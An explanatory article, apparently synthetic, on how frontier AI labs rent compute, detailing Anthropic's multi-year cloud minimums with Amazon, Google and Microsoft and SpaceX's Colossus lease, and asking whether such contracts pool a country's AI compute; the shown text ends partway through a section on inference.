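# Cloud Rental and Compute Contracts: Do Markets Pool a Country's AI Computing Power?

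## How AI companies rent computing power, and what pooling means

Companies that develop AI models need very large numbers of specialized chips, first to train the models and then to run them for users, which is called "inference". The computing power of these chips is called "compute". Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them.

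The two labs rent from cloud companies. The largest of these, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, counting Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A group of younger companies, called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. They include CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda. Suppliers also rent from one another. The Information reported that in one week of November 2025, Microsoft rented extra capacity from Lambda and the Australian firm Iren, and Amazon's cloud unit rented some from Cipher Mining.

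Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so these contracts matter for public policy. A government that wanted its country's compute behind a single AI effort could order the labs to merge. Rental contracts might achieve part of the same result without an order, by pooling compute. Here, "pooling" means that one AI project uses compute belonging to several owners, without necessarily moving or buying the chips. How much compute the market already pools, and how much more it could pool quickly, depends on what the contracts let each party do.

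### Owners, landlords and users

A data center in Abilene, Texas, shows how many parties can stand between a chip and its user. The site is on the Lancium Clean Campus, according to Converge Digest. The developer Crusoe is constructing the buildings, which are owned by a joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the fund Primary Digital Infrastructure. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, JPMorgan lends to the owners, Oracle leases the site for 15 years and pays for the Nvidia chips inside, and OpenAI rents the chips from Oracle. OpenAI therefore uses the data center without owning the land, buildings or chips.

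The electricity usually comes from another party. CoreWeave owns its chips but leases the buildings that house its existing data centers. It warns investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that it could depend on both the landlord and the utility to get running again after a power cut.

Labs inside larger companies do not need a rental contract for most of their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get an allocation from their parent companies, which also use their chips to run advertising systems and, in Google's case, to serve outside cloud customers. Google's holdings therefore overstate what DeepMind can use, as Epoch AI states. Epoch AI also names xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, as the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute.

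### Five forms of rental

On-demand rental involves the least commitment. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, bills by the second with a one-minute minimum, and customers can stop whenever they like, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. The supplier bears the whole risk of idle chips and charges more to cover it. Customers who commit to one or three years of use pay a lower rate, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*.

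Reserving capacity assures a customer that chips will be available on the day it needs them, which on-demand rental does not. Under AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* terms, a customer can book machines up to eight weeks ahead, for up to six months (AWS, 2026). The customer cannot cancel, so it bears the risk that the machines sit idle. One organization can hold at most 256 machines on any date, or about 2,000 chips at eight chips per large Nvidia machine. OpenAI was using the equivalent of more than 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025. Standard cloud products are therefore too small for a frontier lab, which has to negotiate its own terms.

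Labs usually negotiate a multi-year minimum commitment, also called take-or-pay, under which the customer owes a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of CoreWeave's customers buy this way, and at the end of 2025 its committed contracts averaged about five years. The customer bears the risk of idle chips and can leave only when the term ends, unless the contract allows an earlier exit. If it does, the notice period matters, which is the time between a party announcing that it is ending the contract and the contract ending. The supplier still bears the risk that a customer may fail to pay, or that nobody will rent the chips after the first contract ends. Sometimes a third party takes on part of the risk. For example, Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that Nvidia agreed to buy any CoreWeave capacity that other customers leave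 unused through 2032.

A whole-site lease covers an entire building or campus. In 2025 CoreWeave signed two leases of about 15 years each with Applied Digital, a data center developer, for 250 megawatts in Ellendale, North Dakota. Applied Digital (2025) expected about $7 billion in revenue from them. A later Applied Digital filing shows that the leases take the full capacity of two buildings and set minimum payments, so CoreWeave owes the minimum even if it leaves the space empty. Under terms that Applied Digital disclosed, CoreWeave may end a lease without a fee if the landlord misses a fixed delivery date. CoreWeave supplies its own chips at Ellendale, but in other whole-site deals the chips come with the building, as in Anthropic's rental of the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX.

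CoreWeave owes rent at Ellendale for about 15 years, while its customers commit for about five on average. Until customers sign for the remaining ten years or so, CoreWeave bears the risk that the buildings will go unused. That gives a neocloud a strong motive to keep its chips with whichever lab can pay for the longest time.

The remaining form is a site built to order, such as Abilene. The risk before completion is that the building comes late or not at all, which ties up the developer's and lenders' money and leaves the customer without compute. Chips can't sit idle at this stage because none are installed. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Crusoe had finished two buildings at Abilene and was working on six more, due by the end of the year. OpenAI had just dropped plans to expand the campus further and chose other locations for that capacity. A customer can walk away from a further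 phase at little cost until it commits to it, after which its position is similar to that of any other take-or-pay customer.

Much of the computing power that the industry announces is conditional capacity, which will arrive only if the supplier first obtains financing, a site, power or permits. Contract backlog, which companies report as "remaining performance obligations", doesn't measure current capacity either, because it counts signed business that the supplier has yet to deliver. CoreWeave's backlog was $60.7 billion at the end of 2025. Labs can train models only on capacity that is already operating, and on June 30, 2026, CoreWeave had about 1.5 gigawatts of power in operation out of about 3.7 gigawatts under contract, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*.

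### Gigawatts, chips and dollars

Compute deals are announced in three units, none of which converts directly into the others. Gigawatts measure electric power, which usually limits how much computing hardware a site can hold. A figure in gigawatts can refer to IT power, which is what the computers draw, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

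Chip counts come closer to what a lab cares about, but chips differ greatly in computing power. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip first sold in 2022. By the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an Amazon Trainium2 chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and a newer Nvidia GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. The measure uses the manufacturer's stated peak, which real workloads don't reach.

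Dollars are the least precise unit because a figure can refer to construction costs, one year's rent or payments over fifteen years. The $7 billion at Ellendale is roughly $1.9 billion a year per gigawatt, and it pays only for hosting. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the computer hardware to fill a gigawatt of IT power costs about $30 billion more.

The Abilene site can serve as an example of converting between power, computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that on November 1, 2026 the site had 824 megawatts of IT power, 1.019 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

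| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power to facility power | 824 MW × 1.3 | about 1.07 GW |
| IT power to compute | 1,019,000 ÷ 824 MW | about 1,240 H100-equivalents per MW |
| Compute to physical chips | 1,019,000 ÷ 2.5 | about 400,000 chips |
| Capital cost per unit of IT power | $31.2 billion ÷ 0.824 GW | about $38 billion per GW |

The Decoder's description of the plan independently supports the third line, since eight buildings for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips each also makes 400,000. However, the ratios apply only to this site and this generation of chips. A megawatt of Trainium2, for example, yields only about 750 H100-equivalents.

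Comparing whole companies by power can give a very different result from comparing them by spending. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Its reported bill for cloud compute that year was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper, or that the two companies may keep their accounts differently. The 1.4-gigawatt figure also comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor.

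### The largest project's share

Two countries can have the same total compute and differ widely in what their leading AI project can do with it. The largest project's share captures the difference:

*largest project's share = compute that the country's biggest AI project can use ÷ all AI compute in the country*

Suppose that countries A and B each have 10 million H100-equivalents. In A, five labs can use 1 million each, and the other 5 million rank advertisements, serve business customers and do scientific work. The largest project's share of the country's total is 10%. In B, one lab can use 4 million, for a share of 40%. If the biggest lab in A then rents 2 million more from cloud companies and 1 million from a rival, its share also rises to 40%, though no chip has moved or changed owner and A's total has not changed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively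 estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

The denominator of the fraction is hard to determine. Epoch AI's ownership data record the nationality of the company that owns the chips, but not where the chips are. American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent from clouds outside China. A government's power over a chip may depend on the owner's nationality or on the chip's location.

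The top half depends on what "use" means, because control over compute can mean three things. One is ownership. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and will decide who gets them when OpenAI's contract ends, but until then it cannot simply give them to another lab. A second is the right to use chips, which OpenAI holds at Abilene and which the largest project's share is meant to count. The limits of that right can be unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using an amount of compute that Epoch AI estimates is equal to up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI cannot reassign those chips to research, so they should not count toward its share.

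The third meaning of pooling is the ability to run one job across all the chips. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange results, and distance slows those exchanges, so AWS places the machines in a reserved block close together. A lab with rights to chips of three different makes at five sites does not have the equivalent of one machine five times the size. Anthropic's fleet, for example, mixes Nvidia chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs.

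The importance of having compute in one place depends on the work. Inference and separate experiments split easily among sites. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs. If that pattern holds, scattered compute is very useful to a lab, even when it can't support one enormous training run.

Computing power would matter most in a takeoff, a period when AI progress accelerates sharply, largely because AI does AI research. Both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments would need computing power, so the project with the most of it could plausibly pull ahead of the others. A government might then consider merging its country's AI projects.

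To make such a merger unnecessary, as far as compute is concerned, the market would have to bring one project a share comparable to what the merged labs would have had together. The project would need the right to turn that compute to research, at sites large enough for its biggest jobs. It would need it while the takeoff was still under way, and on terms that kept a supplier from taking the chips back halfway through. (A merger would also combine staff, models and trade secrets, which no rental of chips can do.)

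Rivalry between labs is the obvious obstacle to pooling. A lab that expects to win an AI takeoff has strong reason to keep its compute just when another lab would pay the most for it, though a lab that has fallen behind may prefer to rent its compute out. A take-or-pay contract that secures a million chips for one lab also keeps them from every other lab until the term ends or the holder agrees to give them up.

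## Anthropic's minimum-spending contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion for cloud computing over the next decade, whether or not it uses the machines. The terms became public through the registration statement, called an S-1, that Anthropic had to file to list its shares in the United States. Anthropic published the first version on October 26, 2026 and amended it three times in November. The regulator declared the statement effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026), and the share sale closed two days later.

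Anthropic's minimum spending with Google rose from about $114.5 billion in the first version to about $121.3 billion in the November 2 amendment, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic's obligations to all its suppliers and landlords, mostly for compute, were $895.4 billion in that amendment and $900.9 billion in the next, on November 10. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the later total but does not break it down by supplier.

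### The three minimums

Two newsletter articles cover the supplier terms in detail. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) is based on the first version of the IPO filing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) is based on the November 2 amendment. The minimums and dates below are from the amendment.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Anthropic's exit rights | If Anthropic uses too little |
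|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Pays the difference |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered | Still owes the minimum |

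(Zinner gives May 2033 as the end of the Microsoft contract, a month earlier than Sean.)

Weak demand or better chips from another supplier therefore wouldn't free Anthropic from its commitments. If it had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the other $20 billion and get nothing in return, subject to some adjustments and exceptions that neither writer spells out. Nor does either say whether Amazon and Google check for a shortfall every year or only at the end. Anthropic would have years to catch up if they checked only at the end, but with annual checks it could have to pay as soon as growth slowed.

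By Sean's arithmetic, Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft over the life of each contract. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as the suppliers deliver capacity.

These minimums are a better guide to what Anthropic owes than the figures in deal announcements. The Microsoft deal, for instance, first appeared in November 2025 as a $30 billion commitment, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An earlier press report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that sum covered the same agreements as the prospectus. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's TPU chips, from Google and others, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this but leaves the estimate out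 of its table of obligations because the amount depends on pricing and how much capacity arrives.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are less rigid, since either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the long, fixed part of its compute supply. Under them, three competing companies have each set aside capacity for the same lab, in most cases into the 2030s. This already achieves some of the pooling that a government might otherwise have to order.

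### Suppliers that finance their customer

All three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, and two of them have promised it more money.

Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Until December 2030, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more. Whether Google must pay depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If revenue misses its targets, Google can defer the money that depends on them. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic blacked them out in the published contract, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are. Rijo puts the Google funding that can depend on revenue at $30 billion, which matches the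 whole package, including the $10 billion already paid.

Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion line by the end of June. The line shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic closed a private placement of shares on the same day as the offering (Anthropic, 2026). If Google used its full option, $10 billion of the line remains.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic depends on capacity instead of revenue. In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. The later investment seems to combine a $15 billion facility, which opens in steps of $5 billion as the companies reach capacity milestones, with an option for Amazon to invest up to $5 billion more. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the option in Amazon's quarterly report.

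Accounts differ on who must meet the milestones. Zinner writes that Anthropic must, whereas Cape Fear Advisors, reading Amazon's report, write that the facility opens as Amazon delivers compute. Amazon's own report is the more direct source, and its version makes commercial sense because Anthropic would receive money at about the time it starts being billed for the new machines. Either way, the facility expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, in about May 2029, while the spending minimum runs for almost seven more years.

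Amazon may own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%. Each can waive its own cap, which suggests that the caps benefit the investors at least as much as they protect Anthropic. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans because converting them into shares, as planned, would have taken it past 12%. When these loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Any future funding that would take either investor past its cap also remains an interest-free loan.

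The suppliers' shares also do not let them direct what Anthropic does with its compute. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares are mostly non-voting. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Any influence Amazon and Google have comes from the machines and money they control.

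### One dollar around the loop

Suppose Amazon finishes enough capacity to reach a milestone, and Anthropic draws a dollar from the $5 billion that this releases.

1. Amazon pays Anthropic the dollar and receives shares, or an interest-free loan if the shares would take it past 12%.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Amazon's cloud unit for a few moments of chip time. The payment counts toward the $110.0 billion minimum.
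3. Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue. It spends part of it on electricity and upkeep and can put the rest toward more chips and buildings.
4. The new capacity brings the next milestone closer, which releases another $5 billion.

At the end, Amazon has its dollar back, minus the cost of running the machines, and owns slightly more of Anthropic. Anthropic has used a dollar's worth of compute and has in effect paid for it with shares.

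Even if Amazon, Google and Microsoft invested everything they have offered, Anthropic would have to find almost four-fifths of the $276 billion in minimum spending elsewhere, from its customers and other investors. The figures therefore support only part of the common complaint that the supplier in such deals is buying its own product and calling it demand. Amazon's 2026 package is worth at most $25 billion, or 23% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon. Google's is worth at most $30 billion, or 25% of its minimum, and Microsoft said in 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion, or 11%. Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion before fees in its public offering alone, by selling about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each.

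The complaint is stronger for reported profits. Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). That gain is an estimate of value, and such estimates vary a good deal. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

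These loops also concentrate risk. If Anthropic's business failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and much of its investment at the same time. Anthropic faces a different problem with Google, which can withhold funding if Anthropic's sales fall short of its revenue targets, even though Anthropic's minimum payments stay the same.

### Announced and running capacity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, in return for more than $100 billion over ten years. The deal covers Amazon's Trainium2 through Trainium4 AI chips, with an option on later generations. Anthropic was then using more than a million Trainium2 chips. At two-thirds of an H100 each, that is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, drawing a little under 0.9 gigawatts of IT power. The full 5 gigawatts would be several times what Anthropic was running on Amazon's chips when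 it signed.

Anthropic expected a significant amount of Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and large-scale Trainium3 capacity later that year. Amazon plans to start delivering Trainium4 in 2027 and says it will perform six times as many 4-bit operations as Trainium3. Amazon also expected customers to have claimed nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of 2026, so a lab that tried to buy a large block after that would mostly have had to wait for Trainium4.

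The $110.0 billion minimum payment probably wouldn't buy the full 5 gigawatts. Spread over 5 gigawatts, it comes to $22 billion per gigawatt for the whole ten years, while the Abilene site cost about $38 billion per gigawatt just to build and equip. The true gap is smaller, because Amazon's own chips are cheaper than the Nvidia chips at Abilene and capacity that comes online late in the term earns fewer years of rent. Even so, Anthropic should expect to spend more than the minimum if it wants all 5 gigawatts, which is the most it has arranged to receive.

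Anthropic has arranged about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity on Google's TPU chips, starting in 2027. Its May 2026 funding announcement mentions 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs under agreements with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. None of this capacity was available to train a model in 2026.

Microsoft's contract only began in November 2026, and Microsoft had just told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Sean does not say whether any of the late capacity was meant for Anthropic. If it was, Anthropic can cancel the undelivered part, but cancelling would not replace the missing chips.

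The delays help to explain why Anthropic's third quarter was expensive. Its long contracts had secured a lot of capacity for later years but too little for the summer of 2026. From July to September it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. It told investors in the amended prospectus that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and gave the short-term compute as a main reason, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching program.

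### Running one model family on several kinds of chip

Contracts with three clouds are worth much less to a lab whose software runs on only one kind of chip. Anthropic's mix includes Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds AMD chips to that list.

A trained model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called weights. The weights are easy to move from one type of chip to another, but the code that uses them isn't. Programs for Nvidia chips rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, TPUs need a different compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for the chip), and Trainium has its own set of tools. To run models quickly, engineers write or tune the most common operations separately for each type of chip, especially the multiplication of large tables of numbers.

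The chips also differ in memory and wiring. A large model has to be split over many chips, and the best split depends on how much each chip can hold and how fast it can pass results to its neighbors. Engineers who have found a good split for TPUs may have to start again for Trainium. They also have to compare the model's answers across chips, because chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences can build up over billions of operations. Without this check, a customer could get a worse answer from one cloud than from another.

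Once a model runs well everywhere, another program has to assign the work. Anthropic calls this program a "proprietary orchestration layer" and says it took years of heavy investment to build. According to Forlini, it assigns chips to each workload across the different clouds, which lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. The description comes from a document meant to attract investors, and Forlini gives no figures for the efficiency Anthropic loses when it moves a job from one type of chip to another.

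The software lets Anthropic use its suppliers' capacity as a shared pool for many separate jobs. If customers send more requests during the day, for example, Anthropic can serve them from whichever cloud has spare capacity and leave other chips for its researchers. The software doesn't help with the biggest training runs, which normally stay on one type of chip at one site or a few well-connected ones. For those runs, the size of Anthropic's largest single cluster matters more than the sum of its contracts. GIC's copy of the May announcement, which came after the large deals with Google and Microsoft, still describes Amazon as Anthropic's main training partner.

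The same work affects how easily compute could move from one company to another. A lab that has used only Nvidia chips would need time and experienced engineers before it could make good use of a large block of TPUs. Anthropic has already done most of this work, so it can bid for almost any large block of AI chips that comes onto the market.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop or sell AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. It adds that suppliers may learn about its business and its need for compute, and use that knowledge to compete against it.

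A warning of this kind is weak evidence that anything has happened, because companies that sell shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if one comes true. But the motive is real, especially at Google, where DeepMind trains its models on the same family of chips that Anthropic rents, so when chips are short, renting TPUs to Anthropic leaves fewer for Google's own researchers.

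Google and Amazon also have good reasons to keep delivering. They collect the minimums only for capacity they supply, and they own part of Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's commitment equals about 19% of the contract backlog that Amazon's cloud unit reported at the end of September. A cloud company that took back a customer's chips would also frighten its other large customers, who have signed similar contracts.

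These reasons would be weaker if the chips became worth far more to the supplier than the rent. Anthropic's main protection would then be its right to leave after a serious breach, which mostly protects its money. It could stop paying Google, but it would still have to find a comparable number of chips in a market where others had already booked them. A court might award damages, but probably long after Anthropic needed the compute.

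Outsiders can't tell whether the contracts contain stronger terms, such as penalties for late delivery or guaranteed priority over the supplier's own projects. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its first filing. According to Rijo's list, they include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but none of the three cloud contracts.

Anthropic has begun to reduce its exposure through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find sites and power and Anthropic leases the equipment. Having three suppliers also helps, because they are unlikely to all hold back capacity at once except in a general shortage, when each would want more chips for itself.

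### Why a fixed bill makes slowing down costly

A supplier has to order chips and arrange power long before a customer can use them. It will do so on a large scale only if it is fairly sure that someone will pay. In return for committing to minimum spending, Anthropic gets a lower price and a claim on machines that may not exist yet, so a competitor with more cash next year can't simply outbid it for them.

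Anthropic's own customers, however, have made few promises of this kind. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, while Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for the twelve months after September come to $70.7 billion.

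Anthropic can pay that bill. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale has since added to it. The following years depend much more on growth. By the end of 2030 Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion amounts to $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than half just to match the average bill, before Anthropic paid a single salary. (It might avoid part of the bill by ending the SpaceX agreements early.)

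If Anthropic's revenue fell by half from its third-quarter level, to about $34 billion a year, its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, averaged over the contracts' terms, would use up all of it. Google could then also defer the funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025, before the company signed the Amazon and Google contracts, that Anthropic will lose customers to competitors if it buys too little compute and may not earn enough to pay for it if it buys too much. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This approach is cautious only if the forecasts are sound, and Anthropic has little history to base them on because its first-half revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year.

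Anthropic would owe just as much if it chose to slow down, for instance to spend longer on safety tests before training a stronger model. The minimums don't require it to train anything. It could use the chips for safety research or to serve customers with its existing models, and serving customers could even raise its revenue in the short run, as long as demand exceeded its capacity. If competitors later released better models and customers began to leave, Anthropic would be paying for machines it couldn't fill. Its cheapest option might then be to let another lab use them, if the supplier agreed, which would give a rival the capacity that the minimums had reserved for one project.

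## SpaceX's lease of its Colossus data centers to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026 Anthropic rented more than 220,000 working chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and expected access to all of them within the month. SpaceX had acquired Musk's AI company xAI on February 2, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, and it had built the Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, to train them. Over the following months the monthly cost of Anthropic's lease more than doubled, and Google also became a tenant.

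### May 2026: Anthropic moves into Colossus 1

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the first of the sites. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts this at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. A new data center of that size can take years to build, but Colossus 1 already had its chips, power and network. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia chips, so it didn't have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar type of chip.

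On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying users. It also stopped lowering those limits at busy times for its Pro and Max plans and raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models. Dario Amodei told a conference that day that the purpose of the deal was to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

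The lease soon expanded to a second site, Colossus 2. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would also take a growing number of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips there throughout June. The price became public on May 20, when SpaceX filed to list its shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the machines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the three-year total at nearly $45 billion.

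*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings about the lease. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12, the lease covers about 325,000 chips at the two sites, nearly 50% more than Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier.

### Why SpaceX rented to a competitor

SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok, according to a June 12 Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported that when SpaceX tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, it ran into delays that aging network equipment made worse. Light takes about 80 microseconds to cover 10 miles of fiber, which is a long delay for chips that constantly exchange results. Every old or overloaded switch on the way adds to it.

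Colossus 1 also contains several types of chip, because xAI built it in a hurry and bought whatever it could get. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimates that it has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

In a large training run, all the chips have to finish one step before any of them can start the next. If each chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. For example, 100 GB200s can do the work of about 250 H100s. If engineers add 100 H100s and divide the work equally, all 200 chips run at the pace of an H100, and together they do less work than the GB200s did alone. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the faster chips more to do, but that complicates the software. SpaceX's newer sites use only Blackwell chips,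 the generation that includes the GB200, so connecting Colossus 1 to them could have slowed them down.

xAI reportedly got only 11% of the theoretical computing power out of its chips, while Meta and Google typically get 40% or more. Tom's Hardware blames the mixture of chip types, but that can't explain most of the shortfall. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so the chips in Colossus 1 are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s when each type works separately. If every chip got an equal share of the work, they would run like 220,000 H100s, a loss of only 12%. If the 11% figure is right, most of the waste must come from slow networks, poor software or a lack of work.

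SpaceX plausibly didn't have enough work of its own to fill Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the data center had more capacity than Grok's users needed, and SpaceX told investors that the lease was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity".

The money was also useful to SpaceX, whose AI business lost about $2.5 billion from operations on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, Reuters reported. At the full June rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, largely for chips that SpaceX already owned and wasn't using well. The AI business made its first profit in the third quarter, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*.

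Grok's developers probably lost little from the lease at first, because they had already moved their training to Colossus 2, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX said in its May filing, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, that it was training Grok 5 there. But the extended lease also covers capacity in Colossus 2, so the Grok team now shares its better site with a competitor. The Next Web also reported in May that all 11 of xAI's co-founders had left over the past year, and the loss of their experience may have further reduced what SpaceX could do with its chips.

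These circumstances made the chips worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. A lab that was short of compute and using its chips well would have had much less reason to rent them to a competitor.

### The price of a chip-hour

The June fee, divided by the number of chips and the 730 hours in an average month, comes to $5.27 per chip-hour. This is an average across chips that differ greatly in speed. Mirae's estimate covers only the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, so the table assumes that the other 105,000 or so, at Colossus 2, are all GB200s. On that assumption, the lease includes 200,000 older chips and 125,000 GB200s. Each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s.

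| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ÷ 730 | $5.27 per chip-hour |
| Size of the lease | 200,000 + (125,000 × 2.5) | 512,500 H100-equivalents |
| Price adjusted for speed | $1.25 billion ÷ 512,500 ÷ 730 | $3.34 per H100-equivalent-hour |
| Price of a GB200 at that rate | $3.34 × 2.5 | $8.35 per chip-hour |

Rents in the open market don't follow computing speed this closely. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) cites figures from the price index provider Ornn showing that in late November an H200 rented for $6.53 an hour and a B200, a Blackwell chip, for $9.07. The H200 rented for about 72% of the B200's price, with roughly 40% of its speed. One likely reason is that the H200 has a lot of memory, which matters in serving large models.

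If SpaceX set its June prices in the same proportion, Anthropic paid about $4.60 an hour for the older chips and $6.40 for the GB200s. The $5.27 average is therefore a fair measure of the whole bill but a poor guide to the price of any one type of chip. The fee may also include volume discounts that a small customer would not get.

### How Colossus could free other chips for research

The mixture of chips that hindered training matters much less for inference, because each copy of a model runs on its own group of chips. A group of H100s can run one copy while a group of GB200s runs another, and neither has to wait for the other.

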